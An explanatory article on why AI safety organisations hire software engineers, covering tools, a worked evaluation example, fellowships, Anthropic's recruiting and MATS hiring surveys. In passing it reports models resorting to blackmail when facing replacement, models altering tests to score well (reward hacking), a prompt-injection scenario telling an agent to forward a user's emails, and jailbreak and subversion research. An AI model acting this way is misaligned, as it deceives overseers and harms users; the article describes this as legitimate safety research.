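# Software engineers in AI safety: why they are wanted, how they are selected and how they are trained

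## What engineers do in AI safety and how they enter the field

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because a system pursues a goal its developers never intended. Part of the field works on law and policy, and the rest is technical. Most technical work now consists of experiments in which researchers train a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude) in a particular way, question it or inspect its internal workings, and measure what happens. These experiments need people to write the programs that train the model, put thousands of questions to it and record the answers, and to notice when those programs fail without any obvious sign.

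### The roles

A software engineer designs, builds and maintains programs of any kind. A machine-learning engineer builds, trains, modifies and runs models that learn from data. Neither job necessarily involves research. A research engineer writes and runs the code for a research project and often helps design it, while employers hire a research scientist mainly to choose the questions, design the studies and interpret the results.

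*Research scientist vs. research engineer*, a short guide to the two jobs, says that, loosely, scientists come up with original ideas and engineers set up and run the experiments that test them. Unlike engineer posts, scientist posts typically require a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences, though papers also help applicants for engineer posts. *A Cheat Sheet for Job Titles in the AI Ecosystem* (2025) reproduces an AI company's advert for a research post, in which the company asks for a record of new ideas in machine learning and the ability to "own and pursue a research agenda".

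Some teams combine the roles of engineer and scientist. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has advertised a single post under the title *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (alignment is the work of making a model behave as its developers intend). The projects included training language models to subvert Anthropic's own safety techniques, building tools to test jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and contributing ideas, figures and text to papers. The requirements were weighted heavily towards engineering. Anthropic wanted "significant" experience in software, machine-learning or research engineering, but only some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with safety. It counted published papers as a bonus.

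### Three kinds of engineering work

A guide from BlueDot, which runs introductory courses in AI safety, divides the work open to software engineers into scaling up research, building tools for researchers, and contributing directly to the research. Its author claims no expertise in engineering or safety research and relied on seven people for feedback, but the categories are useful.

Scaling up starts after a researcher has made an experiment work on a small scale, with 1,000 examples, a notebook (a document that mixes code with its results) and one graphics processor, or GPU, the chip on which models run. An engineer then rewrites the code to handle millions of examples across many machines. In one of BlueDot's examples, raising the use of a GPU from 30% to 90% of its capacity triples the work the same hardware does. The engineer needs only the basics of machine learning for this and can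 ask the researcher about the rest.

At Google DeepMind, the same kind of work extends to the product. Rohin Shah, who leads the safety and alignment team there, told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in December 2025 that his team has plenty of ideas and that the hard part is implementing them. Gemini, Google's main AI model, has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, including speed, languages, following instructions and safety, and a change that improves one can damage others that nobody was considering. So for the past year or two the team has needed more people who will "do the obvious thing and land it", and more software engineering relative to machine-learning research. Shah was describing one team in a very large company, and a small non-profit without a product may well have different needs.

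Engineers who build tools save other people from rewriting the same code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, makes Inspect, an evaluation framework that supplies standard code for prompting a model and analysing its answers. Other tools build on Inspect. The inspect-evals library holds ready-made tests that a researcher can start with one line of code, and ControlArena uses Inspect to compare ways of supervising a model that its users cannot fully trust. For research on the insides of models, TransformerLens provides standard functions for reading what each layer computes and testing what happens when researchers change it. BlueDot says this takes minutes instead of hours. NNsight does a similar job for models too large for a researcher's own machine by giving access to them over a network. BlueDot advises people who want to build such tools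 to treat researchers as customers by replicating one of their papers to learn where the work is slow, then writing documented software that keeps working when someone updates a component.

Engineers contribute directly by running experiments. An engineer with a basic understanding of how models work can test whether a safety technique that worked on one company's model also works on another's, or replicate a paper with one variable changed. Such experiments require far less machine-learning knowledge than inventing a new training method. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that the length of software tasks models can complete was doubling at a steady rate, and BlueDot points to a follow-up that investigated the same question for hacking tasks.

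*How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how much safety work people can do with engineering skill alone. The team wanted to know whether IT consultancies could do safety research under contract. In July and August 2025, eight firms each had three days to write code that makes a model unlearn selected knowledge in stages, build it into an existing codebase, and report progress daily. Safety researchers study unlearning because it might strip a model of, say, knowledge useful for making weapons. Three firms scored above 90%, two earned a conditional recommendation and three earned none. The sample was small and self-selected, since the team had approached 97 firms. But across the trials, even the highly competent firms preferred that somebody else, such as a senior alignment researcher, specify the outcomes and own the direction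 of the research.

### One evaluation from idea to result

Suppose a team wants to know how often AI agents (models that carry out errands using software such as a browser or an inbox) follow malicious instructions planted in a web page. Each task gives the agent an ordinary errand, such as booking a train, and one of the pages it must read contains an instruction to forward the user's emails to a stranger. The agent passes if it does not follow that instruction. The numbers in this example are invented.

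Once the research is designed, an engineer builds the setting for it. Each of the 1,000 tasks needs its own sealed-off imitation of a website and an inbox, so that no agent can send a real email. The engineer then writes the scorer, the code that reads the record of a run and marks it pass or fail. A scorer that checks only for a forwarded email will pass an agent that pasted the same email into a web form, so the engineer compares the scorer's marks with a person's on a sample of runs.

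Models do not behave identically each time, so the team runs every task five times on each of three models:

1,000 tasks × 3 models × 5 repeats = 15,000 runs

At ten minutes each, 15,000 runs take 2,500 hours, or more than three months, if done one after another. With 100 runs going at once, they take 25 hours. This requires more than renting extra machines, because the companies that serve the models cap how many requests a customer may send per minute. The code has to share that allowance among all the runs without letting any stall.

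In the morning the team finds that 2% of the runs have crashed, so 300 results are missing. With 14,700 results left, the loss would hardly matter if the crashes were random, but they seldom are. Long tasks are more likely to crash because they make more requests and have more chances to hit a time limit, and agents are also more likely to make mistakes on them.

If 800 of the tasks are short and 200 are long, and all three models pass 90% of short runs and 40% of long ones, each model's true score is 80%. Suppose all 300 crashes occur on long runs, are equally likely whether a run would have passed or failed, and are left out of the average. The overall score then rises slightly, to 80.8%. But if the crashes all belong to one slow model, it loses 300 of its 1,000 long runs and its score rises to 82.6%, so it looks safer than the other two models even though all three behave the same way.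 If the code counts crashes as fails instead, that model's score drops to 77.6%. The team's published score for this model could therefore differ by five points because of a default setting that nobody thought about.

To fix this, the engineer logs the cause of every crash, lengthens time limits that were too short, and reruns only the crashed runs. Rerunning tasks the models failed would give them a second chance. BlueDot's examples of scaling work include the same kind of tedious work: finding out why evaluations partly fail overnight, handling timeouts, retrying failed samples automatically, and building dashboards that show which samples failed and why.

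Some failures do not show up as missing data. If the page with the planted instruction did not load, the agent never saw the attack, and the scorer records a pass. Only someone who reads the transcripts will catch this, and tools such as Docent help people read them in bulk. Shah says something similar about his own team, which needs good evaluations to test a safeguard and has to avoid tuning the safeguard to the test. Good engineering therefore affects whether a result is correct as well as how soon it arrives.

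### The route in

People usually take an introductory course, then a bootcamp, then a fellowship before getting a job in the field, though many skip a stage. An introductory course such as BlueDot's Technical AI Safety explains the problems and the main lines of research. A bootcamp teaches skills through exercises; the best known is ARENA, a five-week course in machine-learning engineering. A fellowship is a paid placement in which the newcomer does original research under a mentor, who is an established researcher.

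cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a list on a personal website that its owner last updated in November, gives the terms of the main fellowships. MATS, the largest, lasts 12 weeks in Berkeley or London and pays $1,250 a week. LASR Labs runs for 13 weeks in London and pays £15,000. Astra, in Berkeley, lasts five months at $8,400 a month and requires no earlier experience in AI safety. Places are scarce. The same list, relying on a forum post from May 2026, puts acceptance at 3–10% for the selective full-time programmes, around 20% for part-time remote ones and near 1.6% for Anthropic's own fellowship, which drew more than 2,000 applications. These are second-hand figures and good only as a rough guide.

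Moving into AI safety can mean much lower pay for a working engineer. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software engineering job at Amazon with a salary of nearly $200,000 and took a fellowship with Pivotal, an AI safety non-profit, for a third of the pay.

Engineers can also enter the field without going through a programme. They can fix open issues in Inspect or TransformerLens, whose maintainers and users might later hire them, or replicate a paper and publish the findings. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, a recruiting appeal from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes side projects and writing as the evidence that organisations look for. One of her colleagues got his job after he built a website that matched people with AI safety roles. She also reports that many safety organisations cannot grow as fast as they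 need to because they cannot find the right people. That claim should be read with the appeal's purpose in mind. It is also hard to reconcile with fellowships that turn away nine applicants in ten, unless the organisations want something that most applicants do not yet have.

### Employers and the size of the field

Some safety engineers work at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models. These labs give their safety staff direct access to those models and pay the most. Anthropic, for example, offered $315,000 to $340,000 a year for the post described above. Others work at independent organisations, many of them non-profits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research, or at government institutes such as the UK's AISI. Universities still do safety research, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published in December 2025, describes the work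 moving to companies and non-profits that have more money and can act faster. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs and a team of expensive engineers, which no computer science department can match.

All of these together employ few people. The best recent count of the whole field, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The technical figure for 2022 was about 300. The compiler listed every organisation found in a search, 70 of them technical, and estimated the staff of each from its website. This method probably misses many people, especially academics who do safety research without calling it that. A member of one Berkeley group said the group had 18 technical staff, while the count listed 10.

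Counts of safety staff at the labs alone vary with the definition. The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson could not get staff numbers from the labs, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, to search LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in Mint in March 2026, reports that the firm found 373 full-time safety staff among the more than 11,000 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Glass.ai used a broad definition that included security staff and temporary fellows. It found 119 people at Anthropic, compared with 40 in the September 2025 count. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all said the estimates were too low and declined to supply better ones.

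Even if the true number of technical staff is double the 600 estimated, the field is tiny compared with the profession it recruits from. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that about 519,000 people in the United States were working in AI development in March 2026. Because the field is so small, one large employer can shift the whole market. A lab that hires fifty engineers from outside the field enlarges a technical workforce of 600 by about 8%.

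## Anthropic's search for engineers since 2021

In November 2021 Andy Jones, an Anthropic employee, posted an appeal called "AI Safety Needs Great Engineers" on two online forums whose readers worry about the risks of AI. Anthropic was less than a year old. Jones wrote that the company would always welcome more researchers and operations staff, but that a shortage of great engineers was what limited its safety work. Several other safety organisations had told him they felt the same.

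### Why GPT-3 created a need for engineers

Jones's argument starts with GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in May 2020, which could handle a much wider range of tasks than people had expected. He did not think GPT-3 was dangerous in itself, but he thought it might already have weaker forms of some problems people feared in future systems, and that solving them in GPT-3 might help to solve them later. People in AI safety could now run experiments, whereas before GPT-3 they could mostly only predict what might go wrong.

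Experiments on a real model need custom software, and Jones estimated that such projects run to hundreds of thousands or millions of lines of code. When Anthropic tried to hire, it found that few people in AI safety had learned to manage code on that scale, because the field had had little use for the skill until about 18 months earlier.

These experiments clearly need engineering, but it is less clear whether the main limit was engineers rather than money, computing power or people with good ideas. Jones relied on his own experience and on conversations with other organisations, gave no figures on unfilled posts, and was recruiting for his employer. MATS later asked hiring managers about this more systematically.

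Jones also wanted to change how engineers thought about research. Many were used to researchers writing a rough prototype and handing it to engineers to clean up. He suspected that this put good engineers off engineering posts, so they applied for research posts instead and did badly because employers judged them on their weaker skills. With large models, even the prototype needs serious engineering, so the two jobs merge from the beginning.

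His evidence was a few anecdotes. The GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers. Some of Anthropic's purest engineers spent weeks studying learning curves, which show how a model improves during training, and testing variations on a model's design. One of its purest researchers spent a week rewriting the protocol that lets programs on different machines call each other. The new hire his colleagues were most excited about was an engineer who built academic computing clusters as a hobby.

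Jones firmly required only that candidates be great software engineers and easy to get on with. Many of Anthropic's engineers also had experience of distributed systems (programs that run across many machines) or numerical computing, could read current machine-learning papers, had thought a lot about AI safety, or knew a specialist field such as security. Several had at most one of these advantages.

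### The pull-request test

Jones wrote that people should apply if they could, with a few weeks' work, write a new feature for a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He said the same of anyone who could reach that level with a month or two of effort.

A library is ready-made code that other programs use. PyTorch, the library Jones mentions, supplies the basic operations for building and training models. Its code is public, and anyone can propose a change to it. Programmers call the proposal a pull request because the contributor is asking the maintainers to pull the change into the official version.

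If a PyTorch function gives wrong answers for very large inputs, a contributor first writes a few lines of code that reproduce the error. They then trace the calculation from the user-facing Python code to the lower-level code that does the arithmetic. They correct the fault in their own copy and add a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. Once they open a pull request, automated checks run the library's existing tests to see whether the change breaks anything else. A maintainer then reads the change, probably asks for revisions, and accepts or rejects it.

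Someone who can contribute to PyTorch can navigate a large codebase written by strangers, change one part without breaking the rest, and get the change past a critical reviewer. Jones liked this test because it closely resembled his and his colleagues' daily work. Someone who passed it could probably contribute to Anthropic's internal code too.

But a bug fix is little evidence of whether its writer would choose a useful experiment, or realise that crashed runs had made one model look safer than another, and no evidence of what they think about AI risk. So when Jones met people in person, he added a second half to the test by asking for their thoughts on AI and the future, hoping for a nuanced, considered answer.

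The test was also hypothetical. Jones did not ask anyone to submit a pull request, so overconfident engineers could pass and modest ones could fail. It would work less well today because coding models can write much of a pull request, and Anthropic says Claude writes most of the code the company merges.

### Objections from readers

Several readers thought "great" was too vague. One asked Jones to name the skills he needed, and pointed out that engineers can be great in ways unrelated to machine-learning libraries. Jones replied that he had left the description broad on purpose. He and other engineers in the field had tried hard to define great engineering, but had found that every list of skills failed to capture it. He was looking for tacit knowledge, and the pull-request test was the best description he had.

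Another reader observed that a contributor must know a library's shortcomings before thinking of an improvement, and suggested that safety engineers publish a few difficult practice problems instead. These would have been fairer to outsiders and would have given people a test they could try rather than a thought experiment.

A critic objected at greater length to the second half of the test, arguing that asking for someone's thoughts on AI selects for confident speakers. Other technology companies already reject people who talk well but code badly, the critic said, so Anthropic's applicants would include a disproportionate number of them. They could also rehearse an answer now that Jones had published the question. Jones replied that the question was only for engineers to ask themselves, and declined to discuss how Anthropic ran its interviews.

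One reader asked how engineers could be scarce when most people at the effective altruism meetups they had attended in the San Francisco Bay Area and Boston seemed to be software engineers. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and AI safety draws many of its recruits from it. Jones replied that many engineers did not know they were needed, and that many lacked the right experience, by which he meant experience with numerical and distributed systems more than machine learning. He added that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good" software engineers.

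Anthropic also wanted staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in San Francisco, and Jones admitted that this requirement lost the company some talent. One experienced engineer wrote that he could only work remotely and part-time because he was raising a child. A reader in Ukraine asked about remote work and learned that it was unlikely for the foreseeable future.

Many engineers were willing to help, so the shortage Jones described was of people who met all of these conditions at once. Redwood Research, one of the organisations he recommended, had just received 500 applications for a machine-learning bootcamp. It raised the number of places from 20 to 30 and still turned away many people it considered promising. A self-taught web programmer wrote that he had spent four frustrating years looking for a way in. He thought people in the field kept saying that AI was an emergency but that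 only the top 1% of programmers, living in the right place, could help.

Jones was more encouraging to experienced developers who knew almost nothing about machine learning. He estimated that those comfortable with multivariable calculus, linear algebra and probability needed a few months of full-time study before their lack of machine learning knowledge stopped being the obstacle to getting hired. He expected those without the mathematics to take longer, but would not estimate how long, because people differ more in how easily they learn mathematics than in how easily they learn machine learning.

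### Ought's case for product builders

In 2022 Ought, a research non-profit building an AI research assistant called Elicit, replied that besides great engineers, AI safety needed people who build products, including web developers, designers and product managers. Researchers now had concrete ideas for making AI safer, it said, and somebody had to turn them into systems that people would use.

Ought's approach was to have a model solve a hard problem in many small steps that a person could inspect, instead of producing one answer by an unknown route. Ought had written a tool to display those steps, but the record for a single question could be a large, complicated graph with a lot of text at each point. It needed a front-end developer to design a display that showed the overall structure and let users examine any step. If users could not follow the record, they could not check the reasoning,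 and the approach would lose its safety benefit. The developer did not need machine learning experience.

Another project was for an infrastructure engineer. Elicit used several models from different suppliers, and Ought wanted a software layer between Elicit and the models to record every request and answer. After thousands of examples, it could train a cheaper model on the record to replace the slow step-by-step process.

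Product managers had to weigh giving users the quick, simple answers they like against showing how the system had reached those answers. Ought acknowledged that it would make too little progress on its mission if it concentrated on features that please users, and that it might only prove its method interesting in theory if it concentrated on research.

Like Jones, Ought was recruiting for itself, and its examples all came from one product, but they show that some safety work called for ordinary software skills. Training programmes have mostly not followed that advice. In a later discussion titled *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers*, one participant thought the field should have more paid training for non-researchers but had no good idea of what it should look like.

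### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Jones had planned a companion post on how to reach his standard, but found the subject much harder than he expected. Three years later Anthropic announced a pilot that would pay 10 to 15 fellows to learn safety research by doing it. They would start in March 2025 and work full-time for six months on a safety project under one of Anthropic's researchers. Each would receive $2,100 a week, and the budget for computing and other research costs was about $10,000 per fellow per month. Anthropic hoped each fellow would produce a paper as first or joint first author.

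Anthropic aimed the fellowship pilot mainly at mid-career technical people who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. In the previous year, its researchers had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators and published many of them at leading venues. The fellowship formalized these collaborations. When Anthropic advertised the next cohort in mid-2025, it said the purpose was to close the gap between industry engineering experience and research skills. Jones had looked for people who were already great engineers and treated anything else as a bonus, whereas the fellowship teaches research to people with strong technical skills.

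The terms have improved since the pilot. For the cohorts that began in May and July 2026, Anthropic offered $3,850 a week (roughly $16,700 a month) for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. MATS is offering $6,400 a month for its winter 2027 fellowship, but also covers housing, meals and travel. Anthropic's fellows are not employees and generally work on public models from shared offices in Berkeley or London. They must already have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, because Anthropic does not sponsor visas for them.

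Applicants go through a screening with references, then technical tests and interviews, then a discussion of research. They must be fluent in Python, but don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience of machine learning. The latest cohort starts in January 2027. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a notice from the University of Southern California's engineering school, recommends the programme to graduating students, so it now reaches well beyond the mid-career engineers of the pilot.

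#### What fellows produce

In one well-known project, fellows gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers showed the same liking, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. The effect appeared only when both models had started from the same base model. Harmful tendencies also passed from teacher to student, even after the fellows had filtered the data rigorously. The finding matters because companies often train new models on text that older models wrote.

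In another project, fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict with their goals. Other fellows built agents that found weaknesses worth $4.6 million in blockchain contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer money automatically.

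Anthropic also credits a fellow with a method for blocking a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. It says the method became a key part of the safeguards on models it considers capable enough to need stricter protection. Most safety research is applied to products less directly.

#### How many publish and how many stay

Anthropic has reported the results of its fellows programme differently over time. *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an unofficial copy of the announcement for the 2026 cohorts, reports that over 80% of the first cohort produced papers and over 40% joined Anthropic full-time. In its own advert for the same 2026 cohorts, Anthropic gave the 80% figure for its "previous cohorts" and wrote that over 40% had received a full-time offer, not that they had joined. In a later advert, Anthropic wrote that 25–50% of fellows received offers, depending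 on the cohort.

Anthropic reports on its current page that it has had more than 200 fellows since early 2025. Over 65% have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company to work on safety. These lower figures are probably a better guide than the first cohort's, because 40% of that cohort was only four to six people if it was as small as Anthropic planned. The drop in the publication rate doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse, since the newest may not have had time to publish, and producing a paper is easier than publishing one.

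If the 35% applied to all 200 fellows, about 70 people would have joined Anthropic this way. That is a lot compared with the roughly 600 technical safety staff in the whole field in September 2025. Anthropic also says it has helped many more fellows into safety jobs elsewhere, but does not give a number.

The fellowship's effect is harder to measure. People who pass such a selection might have found safety jobs anyway, or spent the four months at Anthropic as ordinary employees. To find out, someone would have to track similar applicants who narrowly missed a place and compare them with the fellows. *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, a 2026 audit of 17 programmes, found that none had published such a comparison.

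Anthropic does not publish the number of applicants either. The second-hand figures quoted earlier were more than 2,000 applications and an acceptance rate of about 1.6%. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic Fellows Program 2025* (2025), which relays a company announcement, gives about 32 places for the October 2025 cohort. Since 32 is 1.6% of 2,000, the rate probably describes only that cohort, and later ones may have been easier or harder to enter.

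### What Anthropic asks of engineers now

The fellowship is open to people with no research experience, but Anthropic asks more of applicants for permanent posts than Jones did. In 2021 an interest in safety was helpful but not required. Applicants for the alignment post described earlier need significant engineering experience and some background in AI research and safety. Much of the advert's wording already appeared in *Research Engineer, Alignment Science*, an Anthropic advert from April 2024. In the March 2026 version, Anthropic also prefers people who have worked with large language models, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good answers) and complicated shared codebases. It conducts the interviews in Python and still expects staff to spend at least a quarter of their time in an office.

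Pay for the post has risen to between $350,000 and $500,000 a year, from the $315,000 to $340,000 mentioned earlier. Companies rarely raise salaries that much for people who are easy to find, so the rise is evidence that good AI engineers are scarce. It is only weak evidence of a shortage specific to safety, because Anthropic competes with every other AI company for the same engineers.

Other jobs require deeper knowledge of machine learning. For a job training models to be more honest and less harmful, Anthropic asked for a master's degree, doctorate or equivalent experience, as well as a record of putting machine-learning research into practice. A great software engineer who had never trained a model could have answered Jones's appeal in 2021, but would struggle to get this job and would probably do better to start with a fellowship.

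### Do safety engineers help to build stronger models?

The main objection to working at Anthropic is that it also develops some of the most capable models in the world. An engineer who joins to make AI safer may help the company build stronger AI sooner, which leaves less time to solve the safety problems.

A version of this came up in the comments on Jones's original post, which listed Cohere, a company that sells language models, among the places to apply. One reader doubted that Cohere cared much about catastrophic risks. A Cohere employee answered that its safety team was growing fast and short of the same kind of engineer. Another reader then asked why anyone should expect the work to reduce risk overall, when people were already debating whether OpenAI had increased it. Jones's list now has Apollo Research in place of Cohere.

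#### Work that serves both purposes

The overlap is clearest in particular jobs. In reinforcement learning, a program scores each of the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call a reward hack. For example, it may alter the tests that its code is supposed to pass. Anthropic has advertised for an engineer to build tools that detect reward hacks and monitor the quality of rewards during training. These tools help with safety, because a model that learns to cheat in training may cheat elsewhere. They also make training more effective, because less of it goes into teaching the model to cheat.

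Training a model to be honest similarly makes it both safer and more appealing to customers. Other safety work overlaps much less with work on capabilities. An engineer who trains a model to get round Anthropic's safety techniques learns where those techniques fail, but it is hard to see how that would make the next model much more capable.

Anthropic does not sharply separate safety research from other AI research. In its advert for alignment engineers, it describes its researchers as one team working on a few large efforts. It says their research continues work that team members did before the company existed, including GPT-3, research on how models improve with size, and an early paper on safety problems.

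The fellowship has also widened. USC Viterbi lists tracks for January 2027 in reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems performance, as well as safety and security. By mid-2026 Anthropic was openly describing some fellows' projects as capabilities-focused, meaning they aim to make models more capable. All applicants used the same portal, although the company was working to separate them.

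A newer pair of fellowships is meant to improve Claude's reasoning. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* reports that science fellows in an earlier pilot produced data that Anthropic now uses to train Claude. The new fellowships pay at a rate of $300,000 to $500,000 a year, while the 2026 fellows' $3,850 a week comes to about $200,000 a year. The new ones are mostly for people with doctorates or similar research experience, which explains some of the difference in pay. Applicants should still check which Anthropic fellowship they are applying for.

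#### The case for and against joining

The best reason to join a frontier lab is that safety work there can change the models people use. An outside group may find a better safeguard, but only the lab can build it into its models, as Anthropic says it did with the fellow's method for blocking jailbreaks. Staff can also study models before release and have far more computing power than most non-profits.

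Supporters can add that one safety engineer makes little difference to how fast the lab advances, because famous, well-paying companies can find plenty of people to work on capabilities. One of Jones's readers made a similar point by asking why Anthropic needed engineers who cared about safety, since talented people who did not care would want to work there anyway. If engineers who do care are harder to find, each of them adds more to safety than to capabilities.

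This reasoning also applies to the safety posts. If 2,000 people compete for 32 places, the person who comes 33rd is probably almost as good as the one who comes 32nd, so the lab loses little when a successful applicant goes elsewhere. An engineer with rare skills can make a much stronger case for joining than one who only just got in.

Those who advise against joining worry about how the company will use the work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models better at doing what users want, and it also helped make them good enough to sell. People in the field still disagree seriously about whether it has been good or bad for safety. An engineer who develops such a technique does not decide how the company uses it or how quickly the company releases its next model. High salaries and company shares also give safety staff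 a personal interest in the company's growth, which may make it harder for them to object or leave.

Participants in an online discussion of *The AI people have been right a lot* disagreed about how to count the benefits of safety research. One thought people could argue that faster AI progress outweighs those benefits, but that it was hard to deny that interpretability, the study of models' inner workings, was making progress on its own terms. As another participant understood it, the sceptic doubted whether the AI safety community had made interpretability start earlier or grow faster than it otherwise would have. If it had not, the gains would be real but safety recruits could not claim much credit for them.

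Nobody has measured the net effect, and it probably varies a lot between teams. Testing safeguards at a frontier lab seems easier to defend than improving its reinforcement learning, even when both are called safety work. Engineers who are unconvinced by either can do similar work at METR, Redwood Research or the UK's AISI, which do not sell frontier models but usually pay less.

#### Where trainees go

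A narrower worry is that safety programmes train people who then leave to work on capabilities. MATS reported in 2024 that 3.7% of the alumni it had surveyed were doing so, which is a small loss if most of the others do useful safety work.

The true figure may be somewhat higher, because people who have left safety have less reason to answer a survey from a safety programme. The survey also came before Anthropic opened its fellowship. More than half of MATS's alumni could have taken jobs at frontier labs without raising the 3.7%, if they described their work there as safety. An alumnus who builds tools for detecting reward hacks would count as a success for the programme, even if those tools also helped the lab train its next model.

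## What hiring managers told MATS in 2024 and 2025

Since Andy Jones's appeal in 2021, MATS has twice asked people across the field what kind of staff they lack. It runs the largest fellowship, so it needs to know whom to admit and what to teach.

In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff interviewed 31 people for between 30 minutes and two hours each, and promised them anonymity. That May, yams (an online name), Carson Jones of MATS and colleagues reported the findings in *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They had started by investigating a common claim that AI safety mainly lacks people to lead research, and found it partly true. It applied mostly to mid-sized organisations with overstretched leaders, and even there, skill with people often mattered more than original ideas.

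For a second round in the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They came from labs, non-profits, companies, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, and some were about policy.

### Iterators, Connectors and Amplifiers

The 2024 report sorts people in safety research into three types. An Iterator is a strong experimentalist who uses each result to decide what to try next. Experienced Iterators can predict how an experiment will turn out, and already know what they will run when computing power becomes available. Early on, they may work on a question only because someone told them it was useful, but they become choosier with practice.

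A Connector links experiments to theory. Most Connectors can design and run experiments themselves, but they choose them based on their own theoretical picture of the problem, and some start new lines of research. They usually need a long time to absorb existing ideas before they produce anything useful. One of the report's examples is Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Ryan Kidd, MATS's co-executive director, told the podcast Into AI Safety that he once asked Shlegeris how he would produce more people like himself. Shlegeris said he would have them read textbooks on game theory and evolutionary biology, along with history and psychology.

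An Amplifier knows enough to be useful as a researcher but is best at communicating and managing people and projects. Kidd compares Amplifiers to technical programme managers at software companies, who coordinate engineers and have to understand code but may not write much of it. Few people fit only one type, and yams and colleagues found experienced researchers especially hard to classify.

Iterators are the closest of these to engineers, but Kidd insists that they do more than carry out tasks. They form hypotheses and test them within an established line of research, as he did when he was a doctoral student in quantum physics. The IT consultancies described earlier had competent engineers but wanted somebody else to specify the outcomes, so those engineers would not count as Iterators by this definition.

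Jacob Haimes, who hosts Into AI Safety, asked whether the field was training too many Iterators. A friend of his had compared it to training paralegals without enough lawyers to direct them. Haimes had also met one or two MATS alumni who were technically strong but weaker at forming hypotheses and testing them rigorously. Kidd replied that the people who run labs tell him they already have more ideas than they can carry out.

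### What each kind of organisation wanted in 2024

| Kind of organisation | Most wanted | Next most wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Small technical organisations (fewer than 10 full-time staff) | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
| Growing technical organisations (10 to 30 full-time staff) | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

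Academics also mostly wanted Iterators, though they valued Connectors more than the labs and small organisations did. yams and colleagues left out governance organisations because they had too little data on them.

Machine-learning engineers appear only once in the table, as the second choice of small organisations, but much of the demand for engineers is included in the demand for Iterators. Almost every post at a frontier lab required very good software skills, because many developers would struggle in a codebase as large as Anthropic's or OpenAI's. The labs had a long backlog of experiments, and wanted experienced Iterators with a strong machine-learning background to work through it.

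A member of Anthropic's interpretability team complained in the comments that the report undervalued research engineers. The team had just published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of the concepts a version of Claude represents internally, and the team member thought it would have been completely impossible without engineers solving very hard problems. The team member also said the team's most important vacancy was for managers. A contributor to the report replied that research engineers were mostly Iterators with different technical requirements, and estimated that each new manager makes room for five to ten more Iterators.

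Most small organisations form around one Connector's idea, so they need people to test it and have little use for a second Connector. They are also short of money, and the founders can usually manage the staff themselves. By the time an organisation has about 20 staff, the founders can no longer manage everyone, so it starts looking for Amplifiers.

Another reader compared asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. The answer will be very few, even if the field would benefit from more organisations and people to start them. The report deliberately said little about founding new organisations, so the table describes only what existing employers wanted.

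Iterators were in short supply for those employers but not impossible to find elsewhere. yams and colleagues judged that someone hired from outside the field might need at least six months of further training, and that Connectors were nearly impossible to hire from outside. They concluded that MATS should admit mainly Iterators, because it could identify, train and place them most easily.

### Money for ten juniors, supervision for four

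At the end of 2025 technical employers still wanted Iterators most. Many talented juniors were entering the field, and some organisations had the money to hire them. But Teichman found that many employers couldn't take on more junior staff because they had too few senior people to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the quality of the mentoring suffers.

In this invented example, an organisation has money for ten junior staff. Its two senior researchers can each spend 16 hours a week on supervision, 32 in total, and a typical junior needs eight hours a week.

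32 hours ÷ 8 hours per junior = 4 juniors

The organisation hires four people and leaves the other six salaries unspent. If it hired all ten, each would get just over three hours of supervision a week, and some would spend weeks on experiments that a senior colleague would have stopped on the first day. A larger pool of typical juniors would not help, and more money would help only if the organisation could find another senior researcher to hire.

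To use the rest of its money, the organisation has to find people who need less supervision. Ten people who each need two hours a week would take only 20 of the 32 hours. It therefore looks for people who can work independently from the start, most of whom already have a lot of experience. Teichman calls this "hyper-selectivity".

#### Why references matter so much

It is hard to tell from an application how much supervision somebody will need. A degree is evidence of ability, but its holder may have had close guidance throughout, and a co-author may have done much of the work on a good paper.

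If half the applicants with excellent CVs need two hours of supervision a week and the other half need eight, the average is five hours, and the organisation can supervise about six of them. If it instead hires only people whom a trusted colleague describes as independent, and the colleague is right nine times out of ten, the average falls to 2.6 hours. Ten people then need 26 hours in total, so the organisation can supervise everyone it has the money to hire.

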